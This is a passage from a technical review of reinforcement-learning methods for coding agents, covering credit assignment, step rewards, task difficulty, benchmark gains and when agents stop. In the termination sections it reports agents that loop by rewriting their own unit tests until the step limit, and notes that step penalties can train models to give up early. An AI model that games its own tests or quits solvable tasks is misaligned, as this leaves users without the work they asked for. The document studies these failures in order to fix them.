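GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. In the example, the model might open an unrelated file during a successful 12-step run, and that step would get +1.73, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. In a failed run, the model might find the faulty line but then write a bad fix, and finding the line would get −0.58. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

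With enough runs, these errors cancel out. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a useless step that is equally common in successful and failed runs gets no push on average. But with only eight runs, a useless step can be more common in the successful ones by chance. If both successful runs opened the unrelated file and three of the six failed runs did too, the total push toward opening it is $2\times1.73-3\times0.58=+1.73$. In a run with a hundred steps, there are many steps where this can happen.

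The outcome reward also doesn't favor shorter runs. *SWE-MILE* reports that GRPO raised Qwen3.5-9B's resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6% to 58.2%, but the average run grew from 79.6 to 113.5 steps.

### Scoring individual steps

*SWE-MILE* adds scores for steps that make measurable progress. Each training task comes with a human fix, which identifies the files that matter. The system also repeats the agent's edits in a second copy of the repository and runs the scoring tests there while the agent keeps working. The agent never sees the test results. This process added only about two seconds to the average run.

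The system combines both kinds of progress into a potential, like the one in the previous section's safe reward scheme:

$$\Phi_t=0.05\,f_t+0.2\,\big(p_t-0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b_t>0]-0.5\,b_t\big)$$

The term $f_t$ measures how much of the relevant code the agent has found. It is an average over the relevant files, where a file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The term $p_t$ is the share of target tests the agent has fixed, and $b_t$ is the share of previously passing tests it has broken. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[b_t>0]$ is 1 if the agent has broken any previously passing test and 0 otherwise.

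A step's score is the change in $\Phi$, plus a small share of later changes so that a search leading to a good edit also gets credit. The system adds this score to the run's advantage. Suppose a failed run has an advantage of −0.29, and one edit fixes all the target tests but a later edit breaks them again. Ignoring the shares of later changes, the good edit's total is −0.09 and the bad edit's is −0.49. The good edit still gets a slight penalty because the outcome counts for more than the step scores.

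The model earns nothing extra for reading the same file twice. However, the theorem that potential-based rewards are safe doesn't fully apply, because the potential isn't zero at the end of a run and the system adds the scores to advantages rather than rewards.

*SWE-MILE* compares several kinds of step-level credit using the same model, tasks and harness:

| Training method | Source of step-level credit | Issues resolved | Average steps |
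|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.6% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | None | 58.2% | 113.5 |
| GiGPO | Comparing actions taken from similar states | 58.4% | 93.5 |
| SWE-TRACE | A language model grading against a rubric | 60.5% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | Files found and tests fixed | 63.8% | 81.8 |

The cleanest comparison removes only the file and test scores from SWE-MILE's own method. Without them, the resolution rate falls by 4.4 percentage points to 59.4%, and the average run takes 115.5 steps. The scores therefore cut the number of steps by about a third. The results use the best checkpoint from each training run, which probably inflates the results for all the methods. The team also wrote its own versions of the competing methods, which may not be as well tuned as the originals.

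A language model can judge steps without a reference patch. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores a run's outcome as +1 or −1, then adds the average of several judgments of the step, each also +1 or −1. If a run fails but two of three judgments approve of a step, the step gets $-1+1/3=-0.67$. The method then compares this score with the scores of steps at the same position in other runs. This comparison is questionable for repositories, where one run may be editing at step 20 while another is still searching. Wang and colleagues tested the method on computer use, text games and short coding problems, not on repositories.

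### Why a 50% success rate is useful

Another remedy is to change which runs the model learns from. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one success and one failure with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$, which is highest at $p=0.5$. The number of success-failure pairs is also highest when half the runs succeed, with 16 pairs for four successes, 12 for two and 7 for one.

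Zhu and colleagues also point out that the average squared advantage peaks at a 50% success rate. That holds for their version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by $\sigma$. With the original formula, the average squared advantage is 1 in every mixed group, so a group with one success has as strong a training signal by this measure as a group with four, though the evidence is less varied. The case for 50% then rests more on avoiding groups that are all successes or all failures.

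Prefix Sampling changes a task's difficulty by starting new runs partway through an old one. If only one or two of eight runs succeed, the system replays the first part of a successful run and lets the model continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the first part of a failed run, and the model has to recover. If three to five succeed, no adjustment is needed. The system lengthens or shortens the replayed part until about half of the new runs succeed.

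Replaying means executing the old commands again, which restores the files and history. The replayed tokens don't count in the update, so the model learns only from what it does afterwards. Replaying also helps with credit assignment, because all the new runs share their early steps and any difference in outcome must come from later ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-14B reached the baseline's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300, and in 66 hours instead of 133. Its own best score was 29.5%, compared with the baseline's 27.4%. Qwen3-32B reached roughly the baseline's best level 1.55 times as fast. The main benefit is therefore speed. In a smaller experiment on mathematics problems, adjusting only the hard tasks made training 1.13 times as fast, while adjusting easy tasks as well made it 1.92 times as fast.

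Prefix Sampling can't help when all eight runs fail, because there is no successful run to replay. Wang and colleagues have a language model rewrite tasks when the success rate is below 20% or above 80%, but changing a real repository issue without breaking its tests is harder than changing a text game. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with supervised fine-tuning on successful runs, so that the model follows instructions and formats commands correctly before reinforcement learning begins.

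Better tools can also produce the first successes. Cao and colleagues found that with only a command line, up to 50 of the 64 tasks in a batch could go unsolved. To help the model learn, they added a code search tool that suggested what to search for next, and hints when a command failed or the budget was running low. The trained model did about as well when they evaluated it without the search tool.

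### Hints from a teacher

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model hints about tasks it has failed. The model first tries each of the 817 training tasks without a hint, and the system runs the tests. For each failure, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives the issue, the human patch and the error output. It then writes a hint that gives a plan for solving the problem, explains what went wrong, and lists the files or functions that probably need changing. The model starts the task again with this hint in its prompt.

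If the second attempt passes with the hint, the system pairs it with a failed attempt made without one. It stores the pair with the original task description but not the hint. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and the failed one less likely, so the model learns to produce the successful attempt without the hint. The model gets no hints at test time.

For this, Da and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. They did only one round, so the model never learned from runs it made after the update. This is closer to the offline controller training in the previous section than to the GRPO loop. Their harness was Agentless without its validation stage, so training could improve what the model wrote at each stage but not the order of its steps.

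| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | Resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on successful runs | 20.8% |
| Agent-RLVR without hints | 19.8% |
| Agent-RLVR with hints | 22.4% |

Training more than doubled the score, but most of the gain didn't depend on hints. Hints added 2.6 percentage points, or 13 of the 500 tasks, which is a small difference for a benchmark of this size. Without them, Agent-RLVR did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Some of the training runs came from Claude, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

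Hints may matter more when the model can make many attempts at each task. Given 32 attempts, the model trained with hints solved 38.4% of tasks at least once, compared with 34.2% for the model trained without them. But when Da and colleagues included hinted runs in supervised fine-tuning, the score fell from 20.8% to 16.8%, which they attribute to overfitting to the hint prompt.

*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) reports that its method learns more efficiently than two versions of Agent-RLVR that its team adapted for coding. All the methods compared used the same supervised training, so the comparison measures the effect of the hints, not of reinforcement learning.

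### Learning from failed patches

In FC-SWE, Liufu and colleagues use the model's own failures as guidance, without a teacher. When a patch fails its tests, FC-SWE restores the repository to its original state and starts a second run with the failed patch and test output in the prompt. The model can then keep, revise or discard its earlier solution.

Each attempt gets its own reward. If the first fails and the second succeeds, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because giving both a 1 would reinforce the bad patch. All the attempts on a task form one group, so a task with eight first attempts can have up to 16 runs. If all eight first attempts fail but a retry succeeds, GRPO can use a task that would otherwise have provided no training signal. The copied patch and test output don't count in the update.

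Liufu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,518 tasks, one with GRPO and one with FC-SWE. They tested both on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and averaged the results over three passes. The second-to-last column below gives the share of initially failed tasks that the model solved on a second attempt with the failed patch and test output in the prompt. The last column gives the share it solved when the second attempt started fresh.

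| Model | First attempt | After two attempts, with feedback | Retry with feedback | Fresh retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

The first-attempt column is the fairest comparison, since neither model has received feedback yet. FC-SWE is ahead by about three percentage points, but it also had more training, because every failed first attempt led to another run. To separate the effect of feedback from that of extra training, Liufu and colleagues trained a third version that made the extra attempts without the failed patch or test output. It solved 40.4% of tasks on the first attempt, so roughly half of the improvement over GRPO could come from the extra runs.

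The team did only one training run per method and chose the FC-SWE checkpoint partly by its performance on 100 of the test tasks. The feedback came from the benchmark's hidden tests, which a developer's agent wouldn't have, so the two-attempt scores measure what the model can do with unusually good feedback.

### The same advice in a prompt

The two retry columns also compare prompting with training. For the untrained model and the GRPO model, putting the failed patch and test output in the prompt gave worse results than retrying without them. Only the FC-SWE model, which had been trained to use this information, did better with it. In one case, the GRPO model received test output about an unwanted warning and submitted the same patch again, while the FC-SWE model removed the warning from its own patch and passed.

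The differences are small, each about 17 to 27 tasks out of roughly 900 to 1,100 failures across the three passes. The GRPO model can also start again instead of using the prompt. If it did, it would solve about 50.3% of tasks after two attempts, compared with 52.8% for FC-SWE with feedback. That would reduce FC-SWE's lead from 4.3 to 2.5 percentage points, about the same as its lead on the first attempt.

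A retry prompt may also fail because of its content. Showing the FC-SWE model only its failed patch led to fewer successful retries (15.7%) than a fresh start (17.0%), while showing it only the test output led to more (20.4%). The old patch may lead the model to repeat its mistake.

In Agent-RLVR, adding hints to the prompt from a teacher that had seen the correct patch raised the average number of successful runs across the 817 training tasks from 138 to 165, a modest gain for such well-informed advice. These hints would also be unavailable in normal use, because nobody has the correct patch before the agent starts. Training can use information that exists only for solved issues to teach the model habits that it applies to new ones.

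General advice, such as "check existing behavior before submitting", needs no such information and could go straight into a prompt. Neither Da and colleagues nor Liufu and colleagues compared their trained models with a prompt carefully tuned on the same training tasks. Their results show that training can help a model use feedback on a particular failure, but not how much of the first-attempt gain a better prompt could have achieved.

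## How much does training raise the share of issues resolved?

In most published comparisons, reinforcement learning raises the share of issues resolved by about 4 to 22 percentage points, counting one attempt per task. Models that started with low scores tend to gain the most, and some of them had to learn to use the harness correctly before they could show much coding skill.

### The first demonstrations

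In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev and colleagues at Nebius AI trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, in a harness modeled on SWE-agent. They measured the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning separately. First they ran the untrained model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. After supervised fine-tuning the model to imitate these runs, they applied reinforcement learning in two stages with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every run gets the same reward. The second stage allowed twice as many steps per run.

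The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over ten runs. The May and June columns cover newer tasks that the team kept out of training.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Verified, at least one success in ten | May tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After first RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
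| After second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Imitation added 9.1 points on Verified, and reinforcement learning added another 18.5, about two thirds of the total gain. But the reinforcement learning stages ran for more than 100 rounds, each with fresh runs, while imitation consisted of a single pass of 50 updates. More rounds of imitation might have narrowed the gap. Golubev and colleagues also tested the final version with room for twice as much text as earlier versions, so its 3.3-point gain over the previous version may not all come from training. On the May and June tasks, the second reinforcement learning stage made no clear difference.

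Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) skipped imitation. With a research group called Agentica, the company trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 tasks in the R2E-Gym harness, using only reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. The resulting model, DeepSWE-Preview, solved 42.2% of Verified in one attempt, averaged over 16 runs, up from 23%. (A benchmark released in 2026 is also called DeepSWE. It has no connection to this model.)

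The team also tried reinforcement learning on four models that had first imitated runs by Claude, and none of them improved after 100 iterations. But Golubev's model nearly doubled its score with reinforcement learning after imitation. This may be because it had imitated its own runs rather than a stronger model's, but neither team tested this.

### Training without running tests

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that needs no tests. A badly formatted answer gets −1, and any other answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matches the human patch. Nobody has to install the software, so training is possible on any project with recorded fixes, but a correct fix written in a different way gets a low reward.

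A model trained with reinforcement learning from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when the harness generated 500 patches per issue and used tests written by the model to help pick one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

A second experiment is more useful for measuring the effect of training. Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed changing and let it write a single patch:

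| Model | Correctly formatted | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the untrained model must come from formatting. Of the few patches that the untrained model formatted correctly, 44% resolved the issue, compared with 36% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The untrained model may have formatted patches correctly mostly on easy issues, so this doesn't mean that training made its repairs worse. The 5.2-point lead over the imitation model is better evidence of improved repairs, since both trained models formatted patches correctly at nearly the same rate. That comparison is still imperfect, because the imitation model also learned from other coding and general data.

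Imitation alone produced about four fifths of the total gain in this experiment and nearly nine tenths in Agent-RLVR, but a third in Golubev's. In the first two experiments the model followed a fixed sequence of steps, while in Golubev's it chose its own. Reinforcement learning may therefore add more when the model has more decisions to make, though the three experiments differ in many other ways.

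### Small models in 2026

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning, in five rounds of about 300 synthetic tasks each. In the paper's own harness, Leaf, the score on Verified rose from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and finally 61.5%, averaged over three runs. The final score is well above what the 72-billion-parameter model reached in 2025, but Qwen3.5-4B already scored slightly higher than that before this training.

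Before each round, a stronger model wrote new tasks and the current version of the small model attempted them. The system then revised tasks that were too easy or too hard. One task concerned intervals in a statistics library. The small model never solved the task when the description left out whether an interval includes its endpoints, but always solved it when the description named the faulty method and an input that made it fail. When the description defined the intervals precisely without revealing where the fault was, the model succeeded 50% of the time, a rate that is useful for training, as the previous section explained.

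Synthetic tasks weren't clearly better than real ones. A model trained on about 300 real tasks of suitable difficulty resolved 48.0% of issues, close to the 49.1% after the first round of training on synthetic tasks. The main advantage of synthetic tasks is that the system can keep making new ones as the model improves.

The team used Verified to choose which version to keep after each round, so the reported scores are probably a little high. The choice of version can matter a lot. In one *Arctic-SWE* (2026) training run, accuracy on held-out tasks peaked at 60.1% to 62.0% between updates 220 and 380, then fell to the mid-to-high 50s by update 500.

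### Larger models that companies had already trained

Three companies have published before-and-after scores for much larger models. The figures below are the companies' own, except for two public starting scores that Surge AI used.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO on 5,545 tasks. For each task, the system removes a working feature from an existing project, and the agent has to rebuild it. Hidden tests based on how the original code behaved determine the reward.

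In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. All three work at Surge AI, which sells training data. The reward was the share of new tests passed, or zero if the patch broke any existing behavior that the tests cover.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, further trained two models that their maker had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) started from Kimi K2.7, and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes a successor based on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

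The DeepSWE benchmark has 113 tasks that involve adding substantial new features to real projects. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, not all of which involve programming.

| Training | Starting model | DeepSWE benchmark | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | MiMo-V2.5 | 10.0% → 21.7% | 63.7% → 72.2% | ProgramBench: 4.5% → 21.5% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code | 31.0% → 43.4% | 67.4% → 82.0% | SWE-bench Pro: 60.1% → 64.8% |
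| Pan and colleagues (SWE-1.7) | Kimi K2.7 Code | – | 72.7% → 81.5% | FrontierCode: 30.1% → 42.3% |
| Cognition (SWE-2) | Kimi K3 | 68.5% → 73.0% | 88.3% → 92.8% | FrontierCode: 44.2% → 50.0% |

ProgramBench measures how often a model rebuilds a whole program well enough to pass at least 95% of its tests. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark. SWE-1.7 also gained 4.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 73.5% to 77.8%.

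Surge AI and Cognition started from the same model and ended with nearly the same Terminal-Bench score. Surge AI's gain is 14.6 points and Cognition's is 8.8, almost entirely because they used different starting scores. Surge AI used a public result of 67.4% for the untrained model, while Cognition reported 72.7%. A gain can therefore change by five points depending on who measured the baseline and how.

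Small benchmarks add uncertainty. SWE-2's 4.5-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 amounts to four tasks. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark once. Their gain on SWE-bench Pro isn't statistically significant, even with 731 tasks, but their combined result across five independent sets of tasks is (p < 0.001).

Pan and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", a point after which further reinforcement learning stops helping. Two heavily trained models both improved further, which gives their argument some support. But changing the starting model made a bigger difference. SWE-1.7 scored 37.7% on the DeepSWE benchmark, while Kimi K3 scored 68.5% before Cognition trained it. Kimi K3's maker had also used reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of this 31-point gap came from a larger model and how much from earlier training.

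The quality of the training tasks matters too. Ye and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.5 on random subsets of their filtered tasks, and its score on the DeepSWE benchmark rose from 17.6% with 1,000 tasks to 19.1% with 3,000 and 21.7% with all 5,545. Training on about 8,000 tasks that they hadn't cleaned or filtered gave 17.1%, less than training on 1,000 filtered tasks.

### Does training add new ability?

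A model that used to solve a task once in fifty attempts and now solves it every second time has become more reliable. A model that could never solve the task before has gained a new ability. The one-attempt score, pass@1, rises in both cases, so researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ recorded runs, the usual estimate for a task is

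$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two successes in ten runs, for example, pass@5 is 78%. If training only improves reliability, the trained and untrained models should reach similar scores once $k$ is large enough. Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, according to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

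The gain from training coding agents appears to persist when they get more attempts at each issue. In Golubev's experiment, training raised the share of issues resolved in one attempt (pass@1) by 27.6 percentage points and the share resolved in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10) by 27.4. Kim and colleagues found that FrogNano's lead over its starting model stayed about the same up to eight attempts, which they interpret as a sign that training extended what the model can do.

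Eight or ten attempts are too few to show that training adds new ability. Suppose training raises the success rate on a task from 2% to 10%. The model could already solve the task sometimes, so it has only become more reliable. The gap in the chance of solving it at least once is 8 points with one attempt and 47 points with ten, because the untrained model still fails all ten attempts 82% of the time. The gap falls to 13 points with 100 attempts and nearly disappears with 500. A benchmark mixes tasks like this with easier ones, where the gap closes sooner, so a steady gap up to $k=10$ can appear even if training adds no new ability.

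Zhai and colleagues made 64 attempts per question, though on search questions and not on code. The most relevant questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and tested each on 100 new questions of this type:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
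|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3% | 77 |
| Imitation | – | 73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81 |

Here the reinforcement learning model pulled ahead as attempts increased, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded the model's abilities, but the evidence is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model missed, while the untrained model solved one that the trained model missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so a model may still be able to solve a question it missed. The reinforcement learning model's advantage over imitation, nine questions to one, is harder to explain by chance.

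Their own analysis found that training mostly made the model rely more on strategies it already used, especially those that led to correct answers once it had the search results. This also suggests that training improved reliability.

When Mehta and colleagues examined 83 failed runs of untrained Kimi K2.7 Code on the DeepSWE benchmark, the median run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task, the model built almost everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them where the description specified and passed all 137. Because the untrained model came so close to a solution, it probably already had most of the ability it needed, and training made it more careful.

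Running the trained and untrained versions of the same model hundreds of times on each repository issue would better show whether training enables new fixes or only makes fixes the untrained model could already find more likely. This distinction matters less to a developer who runs an agent once, because a fix that the model finds once in a thousand attempts is practically out of reach until training makes it likely.

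### Sampling several patches and choosing one

A developer can also leave the coding model unchanged, run it many times and pick the best patch. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to make this choice. It reads the full record of a run and estimates the probability that the patch is correct. They trained it by supervised learning on recorded runs that tests had labeled as successes or failures.

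On Verified, choosing among 32 runs per issue raised the share of issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. These gains are about as large as many from reinforcement learning in 2026. But they depend on a good scorer. Four older selection methods reached only 51.2% to 54.6% on the same Qwen3-Coder-Flash runs.

Even good selection misses many correct patches. For DeepSWE-Preview, choosing among 16 patches raised the share of issues resolved from 42.2% to 59%, but at least one of the 16 was correct for 71% of issues. FrogNano produced at least one correct patch in three attempts for 71.0% of issues, but a trained selector picked a correct patch for only 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for a random pick.

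Training can also do better than selecting the best of several untrained attempts. Golubev's trained model solved 39.0% of Verified in one attempt, while the untrained model solved only 31.0% at least once in ten attempts, which is the most a perfect selector could have achieved. Much of this advantage may come from fixing badly formatted commands. After imitation training had dealt with many of those errors, the model solved 43.0% at least once in ten attempts, slightly more than the final model solved in one.

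Training DeepSWE-Preview took six days on 64 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU hours, but this only has to be done once. Selecting from 16 patches multiplies the compute needed for every future task by roughly 16. Developers can combine the two methods, as Together AI did.

A scorer can also supply the reward during training. Shum and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reinforcement learning after a warm-up stage. The model solved 51.8% of Verified in one attempt when the reward was based only on tests, and 54.8% when the scorer's estimate was added to the test result. The estimate probably helped because it can separate better and worse runs even when all of them fail.

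Using a scorer as a training reward requires more of it than using it to select patches. In an earlier experiment, two scorers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the team used them as rewards, training with the first improved steadily and training with the second collapsed. Selection only needs the best patch to get the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the runs. The second scorer often gave failed runs high scores, so training reinforced the actions in those runs.

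### What a comparison in one harness can't show

Scores from one harness before and after training measure how much the model improved at solving tasks in that harness, but they don't separate gains in coding skill from familiarity with the harness's tools and rules.

FrogNano shows how much of a training gain could come from learning to use the harness. Kim and colleagues first tested the untrained model in the R2E-Gym harness, where it scored 8.3%. About 96% of runs reached the step limit, often because the model never used the required submit command. Switching to Leaf, which ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool, raised the score to 37.2% with no training. If the team had trained the model in R2E-Gym instead, its score could have risen substantially because it learned to submit properly, even if its patches hadn't improved.

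Kim and colleagues also tested the model in mini-SWE-agent, a harness it hadn't trained in, both before and after training. The score rose from 43.8% to 56.4%, a gain of 12.6 points, compared with 22.1 in Leaf, so more than half the gain carried over. The untrained model did better in mini-SWE-agent than in Leaf, which means testing in Leaf made the effect of training look larger.

As with the results in the previous section, a better prompt for the untrained model might also have achieved part of the gain.

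## What does training change about when an agent stops?

A run ends when the agent submits or the harness cuts it off. A model that doesn't end its runs well can fail tasks it could have solved, as FrogNano's starting model did by often not submitting. Reinforcement learning often makes runs longer, because a reward based only on tests gives the agent little reason to finish quickly.

### Four bad endings

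The `kernS` bug could go wrong in four ways at the end of a run:

| Ending | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Premature submission | The agent edits the function and submits without running the script again, and the fix doesn't work | The task fails |
| Looping | The agent keeps rewriting its own tests until the step limit | The task usually fails |
| Termination lag | The fix is right, but the agent spends 20 more steps rereading files and rerunning tests | None, but the run costs more |
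| Breaking a right patch | The agent tidies up a working fix and brings the crash back | The task fails |

One run can have several of these problems. For example, an agent that loops until the limit may have had a working patch for the last 50 steps. Reducing one problem can make another worse. Pressure to finish sooner cuts termination lag, but it can make the agent submit patches it should have tested. An agent that checks more can still submit too early, as Yi and Song's controller showed.

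### How long do agents continue after fixing the bug?

A benchmark normally tests only the final patch, so it can't show when the agent first had a correct one. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct version. The agents never saw the results, so the measurement didn't affect what they did.

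If $F$ is the first step with a correct patch and $S$ is the last step of the run, the termination lag is $S-F$, and its share of the run is $(S-F)/S$. An agent that fixes `kernS` at step 8 and submits at step 12 has a lag of four steps, or a third of the run.

The main part of the study ran two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The figures below are medians over the runs that solved their task, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

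| Model and benchmark | Issues resolved | First correct patch | Last step | Lag | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | Step 30 | 48 | 16 steps | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | Step 34 | 54 | 18 steps | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | Step 38 | 95 | 57 steps | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | Step 50 | 108 | 56 steps | 54% |

Two commercial models also kept working after the fix on SWE-bench Verified. The median lag was 10 steps (54% of the run) for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6 steps (36%) for GPT-6 Luna. A fifth model, Seed-OSS-36B, showed the same pattern on SWE-bench Pro, though it solved few tasks there. The harness doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Cim and colleagues moved Qwen3-Coder to mini-SWE-agent, it solved fewer issues (32.4%), but the lag still took up 37% of a typical successful run.

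These later steps also take more compute than early ones, because the model reads a longer history at each call. By the end of a typical successful run on Verified, Qwen3-Coder's prompt text had grown by 30% since the fix, and Laguna-XS.2's by 78%.

After the fix, the agents spent 48% to 63% of their steps running tests, writing new ones and building the project, and another 15% to 29% reading or searching the repository. Further edits to the source code made up only 2% to 6% of the steps, except for Seed-OSS-36B, where they made up 19%.

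Even a few edits after a patch is correct can break it. On Verified, 96% of the Qwen3-Coder runs that reached a correct patch kept it correct to the end, compared with only 61% of Laguna-XS.2's on Multilingual. Another 31% of those Laguna-XS.2 runs broke the patch and repaired it, and 8% ended with a wrong one. Laguna-XS.2 had more opportunities to break its patch because its lag was over three times as long and a larger share of those steps were edits. Across all the models except Claude Haiku 5.5, for which the study doesn't report this outcome, 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one.

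### Why agents have reason to keep checking

The agent has no access to the hidden tests, so it cannot identify which step is $F$. Qwen3-Coder's first source edit on Verified was correct in only about 36% of all runs. The rate was 82% in runs that eventually reached a correct patch, but most runs never reached one. Submitting right after the first edit would therefore usually submit a wrong patch.

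The study's percentages give a rough estimate of what two simple stopping rules would have achieved. The first row below assumes the agent always submits right after its first source edit. The last row assumes perfect knowledge of the hidden tests, so the run stops as soon as the patch is correct.

| Stopping rule | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
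|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit after first edit (estimate) | 36% | 16% | 41% | 25% |
| Agent's own decision | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Stop at first correct patch (estimate) | 44% | 24% | 59% | 52% |

Submitting after the first edit would have lost nearly half of Laguna-XS.2's successes on Multilingual. Perfect stopping would have added about four percentage points there and less than one for Qwen3-Coder on Verified. For these models, better stopping would mainly lower cost, and stopping too soon does much more harm than stopping late.

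No real agent could match the perfect rule, because it doesn't know in advance that its patch is correct. Some checking after a correct patch, such as running the existing tests, is therefore sensible even if it finds no problems. A better policy could remove the steps that give the agent no new information, such as rerunning a test without changing the code. Cim and colleagues sort steps by activity, so their figures don't show how many were redundant in this way.

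The study also can't show how reinforcement learning affects termination lag, because it compares five finished models rather than one model before and after training. GPT-6 Luna's short lag and Laguna-XS.2's long one could come from differences in size, training data or many other factors. Each model also attempted each task only once.

### What the reward teaches about stopping

An example with invented numbers shows how the reward affects the decision to stop. Suppose an agent's patch has a 0.80 chance of being correct, and ten more steps of testing and revision would raise this to 0.82. With a pure outcome reward, continuing raises the expected reward by 0.02, so the best policy continues. A penalty of 0.005 per step would subtract 0.05 over the ten steps, so the best policy would submit. The two choices are equally good at a penalty of 0.002 per step.

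A discount factor of 0.99 also favors submitting here, because a ten-step delay cuts the value of continuing from 0.82 to about 0.74.

Neither answer is always right. Ten extra steps may be less trouble than a bad patch in a live product, in which case the agent should continue. The step penalty has to reflect how many extra steps the developer would accept for a slightly better chance of success.

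Step penalties can also teach a model to give up. Suppose two runs on a hard task both fail, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. With a penalty of 0.005 per step, they score −0.05 and −0.50, so GRPO reinforces the actions in the shorter run, although it came no closer to a fix. A pure outcome reward gives no training signal when every run in a group fails, but a step penalty trains the model to fail faster. This could make it submit too early on tasks where a longer attempt would have worked.

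One way to avoid this is to penalize steps only when the run succeeds. All failed runs then score 0 whatever their length, and a short success scores more than a long one. But an agent that can't solve the task then has no incentive to stop before the limit, which is partly why developers also build monitors to abort such runs.

### What should happen to runs that reach the limit?

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to imitate successful runs by two stronger models, then applied GRPO with four runs per task and a limit of 150 steps. Early in reinforcement learning, the model sometimes got stuck in a loop, writing and changing unit tests without ever submitting. About 20% of runs hit a limit on steps, text or time. These runs got a reward of 0, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

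When the team tested the code these runs left behind, about 24.3% of the runs had solved the issue. Roughly one in twenty of all runs therefore produced a correct solution that training treated as a failure. Song and colleagues think the model was either too unsure of its patches to submit them or had written tests so strict that a correct patch couldn't pass.

They responded with forced submission. When a run reaches a limit, the harness submits whatever code exists and runs the hidden tests. A correct patch then earns half the normal reward:

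$$R=\begin{cases}V & \text{if the agent submitted}\\ 0.5\,V & \text{if the run reached a limit}\end{cases}$$

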